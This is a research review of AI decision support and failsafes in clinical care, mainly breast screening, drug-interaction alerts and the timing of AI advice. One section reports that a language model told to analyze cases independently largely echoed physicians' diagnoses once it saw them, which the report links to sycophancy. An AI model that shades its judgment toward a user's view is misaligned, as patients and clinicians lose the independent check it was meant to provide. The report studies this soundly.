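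People's confidence also affects whether they yield. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that the participant adopted the AI's answer were 42% lower, after adjusting for whether the participant and the AI were each right. If every step has the same effect, the odds for the most confident people are about a ninth of those for the least confident. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 participants, but it suggests a failsafe will have the least effect on errors people make confidently.

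Experts may be especially reluctant to take an algorithm's advice. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports aversion to algorithms in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice, with the strongest aversion among people with high expertise. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians (physiatrists), suggests one reason. Advice that arrives late invites a direct comparison with the doctor's own judgment, and a contradiction can threaten senior experts, whose standing depends on deciding for themselves.

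People under time pressure seem more likely to stick with whichever judgment came first, their own or the tool's. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two earlier experiments that fit this pattern. In one, people saw a risk prediction first, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided before they saw a recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to give up their first answer. In a third experiment, people in a hurry answered faster, and about as accurately, when the recommendation came first. None of the three experiments used experts in the task.

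### Physicians who judged first and used the advice

The order can make people more or less willing to follow a tool. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an article in *Management Science*, reports that it can also affect how well they judge the tool's advice. Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Some received no AI advice, some received it together with the clinical information, and some after making an initial diagnosis. Diagnoses were most accurate when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and least accurate without advice. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they judged first.

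The recordings suggested that this was because physicians who judged first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, judged first and then changed almost nothing. The difference may be that the physicians could examine the AI's reasons, while the radiologists saw only a number and a triangle. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more deliberate than they would be on an ordinary shift.

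*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between the two orders. In the trial, 70 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using a customized version of GPT-4, a language model several generations behind today's. Twenty-seven physicians saw the system's analysis first. The other 43 first wrote their own answers with conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted them into the system and either revised or kept them. In both groups, the system could also produce a summary that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticized each one.

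Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. Answers written with conventional resources alone scored 75% on average. The average was 82% after physicians revised those answers with the AI's help, and 85% in the group that saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it does not show that the two orders are equivalent.

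In a secondary result, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, than those who saw it second. The physicians who judged first were still willing to change their minds. Their scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 8%. They also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance too.

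The AI alone averaged 87%, so these physicians had much to gain from deferring to it. The system also gave them a written criticism and required them to revise or keep their answers. Either could explain why they revised more than the veterinary radiologists did. Everett and colleagues note that the participants had volunteered for a study of AI and may have been unusually open to it. The physicians also worked from written cases, so they didn't have to question or examine a patient.

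*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy improved substantially whether doctors consulted an AI during or after their own reasoning. But residents used it during diagnosis and junior specialists used it afterwards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

### When the tool sees the doctor's answer

Having the person judge first can also affect the tool. In the trial of written cases, the system was instructed to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers. To see whether it had done so, Everett and colleagues checked how often its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 58 cases, half from each group. All three appeared in 48% of the cases where the system had received the physician's answers and in 3% of those where it had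 not.

They link the problem to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Training can encourage it by rewarding answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studied eight models and found that a clinician's diagnosis or plan can lead a model to a better answer or a worse one.

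A failsafe that adjusts its output to the doctor's answer will disagree less often, and its silence will be weaker evidence that the doctor is right. The nodule model avoids this because it scores the image without information about the report. A failsafe built on a language model likewise needs to produce and store its own answer before it receives the doctor's, and a second step can then compare the two. The trial showed that instructing the model to ignore the doctor's view is not enough.

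### Information and verdicts

A tool can give information instead of a verdict such as "transfuse" or "nodule present." For example, it can show that a patient's blood pressure is abnormal and falling. If information alone improved decisions, a designer could show it while the person was deciding and show the verdict only afterwards.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the two kinds of support with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers trained in trauma care. They listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided, under a time limit, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. In three cases, the providers had no support. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as a voice reported them, and the display highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk predictions and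 recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers wrote this output themselves and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The analysis covered 816 decisions and excluded one person who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so there may have been no benefit. The direct comparison of the two displays was also inconclusive. Neither display made people slower. The results support giving people both information and a recommendation over giving them neither, but don't establish how much of the benefit came from the recommendation.

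The recommendations often came too late to matter. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the examination findings, and in 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. When they had answered but not moved on, the recommendation worked much like the second step of a two-step workflow. They switched to the right answer in only 15 of the 66 cases (23%) where their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, and they gave up the right answer in 2 of the 31 cases (6%) where the reverse was true. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the experts could to some extent tell good recommendations from bad ones.

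The participants had mixed feelings about being contradicted. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 had ignored them. An emergency physician found even a wrong recommendation useful because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how doctors use each kind of output in their reasoning. They asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud about intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician worked on four cases, three of them with an AI display. The displays combined eight types of cue, including unusual features of the case, risk scores, treatments given to similar patients and a recommended plan.

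One cue showed that a patient, called Deborah in the study, had a history of heart valve disease. Her latest scan showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI output decided to give her more than a liter. The cue did not recommend extra fluid and was, if anything, a reason against it, but it led the physicians to search for evidence they could use to justify their own decision.

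Information can also steer people. All the displays for another patient, Richard, mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body, though not all recommended a plan. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving diuretics, and nine of the 12 gave them. Only one of the six who saw no display considered them. A designer who chooses which options to list therefore influences the decision, even if the tool recommends none of them.

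Explanations can be similarly persuasive. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment where a language model's explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly.

The intensive care physicians rarely accepted a plan that conflicted with their first assessment. When they did, something in the output had changed how they saw the patient. In the interviews, some said they would want descriptive cues, such as unusual features, only after forming their own impression. "I still want to look through first myself," one said. The study can't show which cues improve care because it did not grade the physicians' decisions. But together with the trauma experiment, it gives another reason for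 a flag to include something the doctor can check.

### Effects on skill and care

These experiments measured short-term reactions, but a hospital may use a tool for years. Over that time, doctors may lose skills they no longer practice, or become less careful because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define two effects that a trial could measure. The "skilling effect" is the difference between people who lose a tool after using it and people who never had it. The "habituation effect" is the difference between people who have used a tool all along and people using it for the first time. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior over repeated use.

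The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, before and after the centers introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This looks like a loss of skill, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed. The AI marked suspected growths during the examination, which makes it decision support, so the study can't show how a failsafe would affect doctors' skill.

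There is some reason to expect a failsafe to preserve skill better than a tool that advises first. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for or diagnose melanoma. The clinicians believed that they develop good judgment by repeatedly making decisions for themselves, which a failsafe still requires. Experienced clinicians often preferred to use AI as a "checker" after deciding. The interviewees also thought that inexperienced clinicians might benefit most from AI guidance before a decision, but are the least able to recognize its errors and might never develop the judgment to do so.

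But deciding first doesn't guarantee that people learn from the tool. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more when the AI gave explanations without recommendations, but not when it gave recommendations after they had decided. Using AI doesn't necessarily weaken skill. In a field experiment on diagnosing lung cancer, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave some of 336 medical students AI during training, some during the diagnostic task and some during both. Each use independently improved accuracy, and students who had AI at both stages were the most accurate. These students were still learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts who use AI lose skill.

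A more specific worry is that a doctor who relies on a failsafe to catch mistakes will search less carefully. None of these experiments measured this. Suppose that 100 patients have a nodule, that a careful doctor finds 80 of them, and that the failsafe flags half of those the doctor misses. If the doctor accepts every correct flag, the total rises to 90. The doctor's own detection would have to fall to 60 before the total dropped back to 80, the same as without the tool.

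The margin is much smaller if the doctor rejects most flags. In the trauma experiment, people who had a wrong answer accepted a correct recommendation 23% of the time. At that rate, the failsafe would raise the number of nodules found only from 80 to about 82, and the benefit would disappear if the doctor alone found only about 77. This calculation assumes that the failsafe still flags half of the missed nodules. If careless doctors mostly miss obvious nodules, the failsafe may flag more than half, and carelessness would do less harm.

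A hospital that looked only at final reports could miss such a decline, because the failsafe would catch some of the nodules that doctors had stopped finding. It should also track how many nodules doctors find before any flag appears. To separate the failsafe's effect from other changes, the hospital could use a design that Wang and Baiocchi propose, in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times.

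## Breast screening: what happens to the cases a tool flags

Several breast-screening programs have used failsafes in routine work and recorded which flags people accepted and how many cancers this uncovered. Rejected flags are harder to judge, because a missed cancer can take years to cause symptoms.

### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

Screening programs invite women without symptoms for mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Many use **double reading**, in which two readers independently examine each woman's images and judge whether to **recall** her, meaning to invite her back for further tests. These may include an ultrasound scan and a biopsy. Arbitration settles any disagreement between the readers, and in some programs a panel also discusses the cases that both find suspicious. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

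An **interval cancer** is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after the earlier round did not detect it. Some have grown since the last mammogram, but others were already visible on it. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who know the diagnosis can see 20% to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier images.

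*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* gives figures for a program without AI that screened 99,013 women, recalled 3,562 and found cancer in 704. Another 162 women had interval cancers, so screening had detected 81% of the 866 known cancers. Only about 1 in 600 of the women who were not recalled later had an interval cancer. A failsafe might catch these interval cancers, along with cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round.

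### A failsafe in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of the German system that pairs sorting with a safety net. In the study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read images from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used image-viewing software with AI made by the company Vara. The other women formed the control group.

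Vara's system contains two kinds of model. One picks out the roughly 60% of examinations that look least suspicious, and the viewer tags them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The other, used for the safety net, is tuned to raise few false alarms and picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The viewer shows nothing about these until the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. It then displays an alert, highlights the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. If either of the two radiologists finally judges the case suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference, where both of them and at least one head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman.

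The safety net is a failsafe, but the "normal" tag is decision support because radiologists see it before they read the images. The absence of a tag is also a hint. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias, since radiologists may hesitate to recall a woman whose images are tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group still sent 8,032 tagged examinations to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women had cancer.

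In that group, 3,959 examinations crossed the safety net's threshold. The radiologist had already judged 1,726 of them suspicious, so the tool did not flag those. It flagged the other 2,233, fewer than 1 in 100 of all examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the flags. The consensus conferences then recalled 541 of those women, and 204 of them had cancer. At least 9% of the flags were therefore right, a high share for a condition this rare.

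Radiologists seem to have taken the flags seriously. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, compared with 30 for those with no AI marking and 16 for those tagged "normal." Some of the extra time may have been spent because the images were harder to read, rather than because the flag made radiologists reconsider.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong. A flag appeared when one radiologist using the viewer judged the images unsuspicious, but the other radiologist read them independently and might have sent some of these women to the consensus conference anyway.

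### Who used the viewer

The comparison with the control group is also difficult because that group received more than its share of suspicious cases. Radiologists could choose a viewer for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronized zoom, which enlarges all four images at once, and radiologists found it awkward to combine marks from different viewers at a consensus conference.

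The researchers had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for which radiologists had read an examination and whether the AI had classed it as normal, and gave most weight to radiologists who used both viewers. The adjusted cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000 women. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

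These results depend heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, the AI group had a higher recall rate (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and a slightly smaller share of its recalled women had cancer. The adjustment reversed both differences. The adjustment may well be sound, since a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as it should, but it cannot replace random assignment. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it does not separate the effect of the safety net from that of the "normal" tags.

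More than half of the extra cancers in the adjusted comparison were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller, 0.4 per 1,000, and could be due to chance. Some in-situ cancers would never have caused harm, and finding them (overdiagnosis) leads to treatment without benefit. Of the 204 cancers that followed accepted flags, 61 were in situ and 142 were invasive.

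Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara paid for the study and took part in its design, interpretation and writing. Three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were radiologists whose practices were customers using its product.

### The rejected flags

Radiologists rejected 1,156 flags, slightly more than they accepted. Each rejection either spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer undetected, and at publication nobody knew how many did each. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project page lists April 2025 as the project's end date but presents only the original paper's results. According to Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, more than half of Germany's national screening uses the company's software.

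The missing number would show how well radiologists told right flags from wrong ones. If 1% of the women whose flags radiologists rejected had cancer, or about 12 women, radiologists would have accepted 204 of 216 right flags, or 94%. If 10% had cancer, or about 116 women, they would have accepted only 64%. In either case, they would have accepted a little under half of the wrong flags. This calculation leaves out any cancers among the 536 women whose flags a radiologist accepted but whom the consensus conference did not recall.

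Evidence from Norway gives some reason to worry about rejections. *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, describes a retrospective study of mammograms taken before women were diagnosed. A different AI tool gave its highest risk score to 39% of the interval cancers on images from the previous screening round. Radiologists might still have rejected flags on those images, and might not have been able to see the cancers even with the region marked.

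Follow-up will not settle every case either. If a woman has an interval cancer in the region the tool highlighted, the radiologist was probably wrong to reject the flag. If the cancer is elsewhere in the breast, the flag may have been a false alarm. If no cancer appears within three years, the rejection may have spared her treatment for a growth that would never have harmed her.

### Flags after two people have passed an image

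PRAIM's flags go back to the radiologist who has just judged the images. Other programs send the flag to someone else after double reading has ended without a recall.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Hungarian screening institution introduced this arrangement in stages. The AI tool, Mia, read every examination it could process, but the two radiologists and any arbitrator did not see its output. If they decided against a recall but Mia recommended one, another radiologist reviewed the images with the suspicious regions marked.

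In the first pilot, one senior radiologist reviewed 396 flags and recalled only six women, all of whom had cancer. In a larger pilot that included the first pilot's site and period, three radiologists reviewed each of 1,024 flags, and one of them decided after considering all three opinions. They recalled 22 women and found 13 cancers. The institution then raised Mia's threshold to reduce the workload. It put the arrangement into daily use, with one of the three radiologists deciding on each flag. Mia flagged 1,186 of 15,953 examinations, and the radiologists recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

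The first pilot caused no needless recalls, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best result. A reviewer who recalls only the clearest cases will have few false alarms but may dismiss cancers that a colleague more willing to recall patients would catch. The follow-up lasted only two to nine months, too short to count interval cancers, so the figures can't show which reviewers better balanced false alarms against missed cancers. Ng worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, Mia's maker.

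*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports GEMINI, a study of a later version of Mia that covered 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia's output stayed hidden during routine reading. The software released it only if Mia recommended a recall and the routine decision was not to recall, which happened in 1,345 cases (12.4%). Two or three senior readers then reviewed the images and the regions Mia had outlined. Their instructions were to recall women for subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones.

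They recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer. A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers settled 63% of the flags within 30 seconds. Seven of the 11 cancers came from reviews of a minute or less, so a quick review was not necessarily careless. Longer reviews more often ended in a recall, perhaps because reviewers gave more time to the images that worried them.

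The reasons for not recalling a woman explain much of the speed. In 53.6% of the cases not recalled, the reviewers found no notable change from her earlier mammograms. In another 30.2%, the region Mia had marked looked benign, and in 7.0% it contained calcium deposits in blood vessels. The remaining reasons included scars from surgery and areas doctors had already investigated. In just 2.4% of cases, the reviewers saw no lesion.

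Mia did not use earlier mammograms, so the reviewers often had relevant evidence that the tool lacked. An unchanged appearance over several years is a good reason to override a flag, so the argument that a flag leaves people with a poor basis for deciding does not apply to such cases. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a tool that compares images over time might produce fewer needless flags. Vara's system already uses earlier images when they are available.

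Not all of the 11 cancers had been overlooked. Four of the women had already gone to arbitration during routine reading because the first two readers disagreed, so someone had considered recalling them before Mia's output appeared. In these cases the flag seems to have reopened the disagreement, and senior readers who could see the marked region reached a new conclusion. The study does not show how many of the other seven cancers the original readers had noticed and dismissed.

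GEMINI also shows that a failsafe may raise no flag because it never read the images, rather than because it agreed with the readers. An IT error kept 4,992 women's images from reaching Mia, and another 1,260 examinations were of types it was not designed to read. A reader who was reassured by the absence of a flag in those cases would have been relying on a check that never happened. A screening program can avoid this by marking the examinations that the tool has not read.

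Three-year figures for interval cancers were not yet available. Some of the study's co-authors had ties to Mia's vendor, although the health service and university team carried out the analysis in a workspace the vendor could not access.

### A third reader at the consensus conference

The tool can also join the two radiologists as a third independent reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tried this with 15,356 women in one German screening unit. The software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. An examination went to the consensus conference if it scored 10 or if either radiologist found it suspicious. Radiologists did not see the scores while reading but had access to them at the conference.

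The program found 115 cancers, ten more (9.5%) than the 105 that double reading alone would have found. The positive predictive value fell from 7.5% to 5.1% for cases sent to the conference, and from 15.2% to 13.7% for recalls. Those averages understate how many extra reviews and recalls each additional cancer required. The software added 861 cases to the conference, of which about 1 in 86 turned out to be cancer, and 149 recalls, of which about 1 in 15 did.

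Nine of the ten additional cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that some may be overdiagnosed. The software also gave lower scores to 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type known as triple-negative. The radiologists and the software made different mistakes, which is what a failsafe needs. But the study counted only cancers that one or the other found. Any that both missed would appear later as interval cancers, and the follow-up was too short to include them.

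The four programs can be compared by counting only the flags on cases that people had passed. For the third-reader study, the table uses the cases the software added to the conference.

| | PRAIM | Hungary, daily use | GEMINI | Third-reader study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or examinations | 260,739 | 15,953 | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Flags | 2,233 (0.9%) | 1,186 (7.4%) | 1,345 (12.4%) | 861 (5.6%) |
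| Flags that led to a recall | 24% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Cancers found | 204 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flags for each cancer found | 11 | 108 | 122 | 86 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The flag rates differ by a factor of 14, yet each program found roughly one more cancer for every 1,000 to 1,500 women. This may be partly because a PRAIM flag contradicts a single radiologist, who will have missed more cancers than two readers would together. PRAIM's figure may also include cancers that the second radiologist would have caught. The programs also differ in their patients and screening intervals, so the table can't be used to rank the tools.

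The threshold probably matters as well. Both studies of Mia calculated the effect of a stricter one. It would have reduced the flags from 1,186 to 457 in Hungary and from 1,345 to 896 in Scotland, and still flagged ten of the 11 cancers in each program. The additional flags at the looser threshold therefore took time to review and found almost no cancers, but without them one woman in each program would have gone undiagnosed for longer.

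### Whether panels trust a flag from software

A panel may treat a flag differently depending on whether it comes from software or a colleague. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on an analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI tool read the images, and any case that at least one of them flagged as suspicious went to a consensus discussion.

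When only one radiologist had flagged the images, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged them, the panel recalled 4.6%, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. That works out to about ten cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, compared with about five per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist.

Karin Dembrower and her colleagues concluded that panels may be recalling too few of the women whom only the AI flags. That is plausible, but the high share of cancers among those recalled doesn't prove it. If a panel recalls only the women with the most convincing AI flags, it will find many cancers among them and might find far fewer among the rest. The researchers also noted that the signs in these images may be less obvious to a radiologist. Data on interval cancers among the women the panel did not recall would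 help distinguish these explanations.

The same analysis suggests that the tool's result can also be useful when radiologists flag images and the tool does not. Among recalled women whose images both radiologists had flagged, only 2.5% had cancer if the AI had not flagged them, compared with 34.2% if it had. The failsafes in PRAIM, Hungary and Scotland don't use this information because they respond only to a possible miss. A failsafe that also prompted panels to reconsider recalls could spare healthy women further tests, but it would occasionally lead a panel to send home a woman with cancer.

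### A trial of AI during the reading

The strongest evidence on AI in breast screening comes from a system that is mostly decision support. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with the AI software Transpara. The software sorted examinations by risk, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. It also showed radiologists its findings as they read. Lehnen and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias," in which low scores discourage needless recalls and high scores prompt a closer look.

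Lund University, where the trial's leader works, reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The higher detection rate could be misleading if the extra cancers were mostly harmless, so interval cancers are a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports them after two years of follow-up.

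| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra cancers found in the AI-supported group did not come with more false alarms.

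Gommers and colleagues showed, as they had set out to, that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, but they did not show that it lowered the rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer, a cancer news site, overstated this result when it wrote that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but that figure rests on 75 cases with AI support and 89 without, and Gommers and colleagues present it only as a descriptive result.

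Even so, MASAI weakens the argument that a failsafe is better because seeing AI output during the reading makes radiologists much worse. If that were true, the AI-supported group should have done worse than the double-reading group, particularly since most of its images had only one human reader. It did at least as well on every main measure. Some radiologists may still have copied the tool's mistakes, since the trial compared overall results and a benefit elsewhere could have outweighed those mistakes.

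Comparing MASAI with the German third-reader study does not show that decision support works better than a failsafe. Both used what the manufacturer describes as the same Transpara algorithm. In Sweden, its use was associated with more detected cancers and less work. In Germany, where the radiologists read first without it, it led to a smaller increase in detected cancers and more work. The workloads differed because the German program added the software while keeping both human readers for every woman, whereas the Swedish one used it to remove a reader from most examinations. When radiologists saw the output does not explain that difference. The two countries also screened different women, and only the Swedish study had a randomized control group.

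None of these studies used random assignment to compare the two designs with the same model. PRAIM compared a mixed system against no AI, and MASAI compared decision support plus sorting against no AI. In Hungary, Scotland and the third-reader study, every woman's images went through the same process, so there was no group in which radiologists saw the output first. A direct test would keep the model, the threshold and the number of human readers the same and vary only whether the output appeared during or after the reading.

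If such a trial used interval cancers as its measure, it would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one in MASAI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). It would need fewer women to detect differences in recalls or in the number of cancers found, but finding more cancers can also mean more overdiagnosis.

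## How often a failsafe can interrupt before people ignore it

Lowering a failsafe's threshold catches more errors but adds false alarms. In breast screening, PRAIM's safety net flagged fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, while the tool in GEMINI flagged about 1 in 8. False alarms take time to review and can make people less likely to heed the next correct flag, an effect clinicians call **alert fatigue**.

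Suppose doctors at a hospital write 10,000 prescriptions, and 100 of them contain a serious error. The table gives invented results for a failsafe at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share of correct flags that doctors heed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 40 | 50% | 80% | 32 |
| Medium | 700 | 70 | 10% | 60% | 42 |
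| Low | 1,800 | 90 | 5% | 30% | 27 |

Doctors correct ten more errors at the medium threshold than at the high one. They heed a smaller share of the correct flags, but there are 30 more of them. The low threshold flags another 20 errors, yet doctors correct 15 fewer than at the medium threshold because they have become used to dismissing flags. If they still heeded 60% of the correct flags, they would correct 54 errors.

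The low threshold beats the medium one only if doctors heed at least 47% of its correct flags. The hospital can't find out whether they will by testing the model alone. The table also leaves out sound prescriptions that doctors change because of a false alarm, which would count further against the low threshold.

### Drug-interaction alerts

Prescribing software has the longest record of such flags. When a doctor selects a drug, the software checks whether it could interact with anything else the patient takes, and interrupts only if it finds a match. It therefore works as a failsafe, but uses a list of rules instead of a model's score. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that the alerts describe the interaction and its possible consequences, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping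 a drug. It reports that clinicians override up to 90% of these alerts, and cites research that attributes the overrides to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are wrong. Suppose 8 of every 100 alerts call for a different prescription. A doctor who changes those 8 prescriptions and keeps the other 92 has an override rate of 92% and has made no mistakes. If 30 alerts call for a change, the same override rate means at least 22 mistakes. A hospital can distinguish these situations only by having someone review the cases.

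Physicians can also override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92% of them. Their most common reason, given in 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. These physicians kept the drug but accepted the warning, although the recorded reasons don't prove that they followed through.

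Overriding is more worrying when clinicians dismiss alerts about serious dangers almost as often as other alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023, an average of 11 per patient with at least one alert. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts about reactions that were not life-threatening and 98.5% of those about reactions that were. Many of the recorded allergies may have been wrong or out of date, but the alerts still seem to have done little to make clinicians treat the dangerous reactions differently.

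Doctors responded very differently to a narrower set of alerts about nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. The alerts concerned patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts over five years. They accepted 70% for patients who break the drugs down most slowly and 61% for the intermediate group.

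The patient's history made a much larger difference. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had previously had one of these painkillers, and 96% of the alerts for other patients. They may have reasoned that the earlier treatment had gone well, which is relevant but doesn't guarantee safety. The higher acceptance rate could be because the alerts were rare, because they were precise, or because it was easy to choose another painkiller, so it doesn't prove that clinicians would heed a larger share of alerts if there were fewer of them.

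### A stop that was hard to override

If doctors dismiss too many alerts, a hospital can make the alerts harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia and published the results in 2010. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a US government summary of the trial, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they consider clinically unimportant.

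The researchers chose a serious drug interaction. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, enough to cause dangerous bleeding. When clinicians in one group placed an order that would combine the two, they got a "nearly hard stop," which they could get past only by taking extra steps. The control group had the usual safeguard, a call from a pharmacist.

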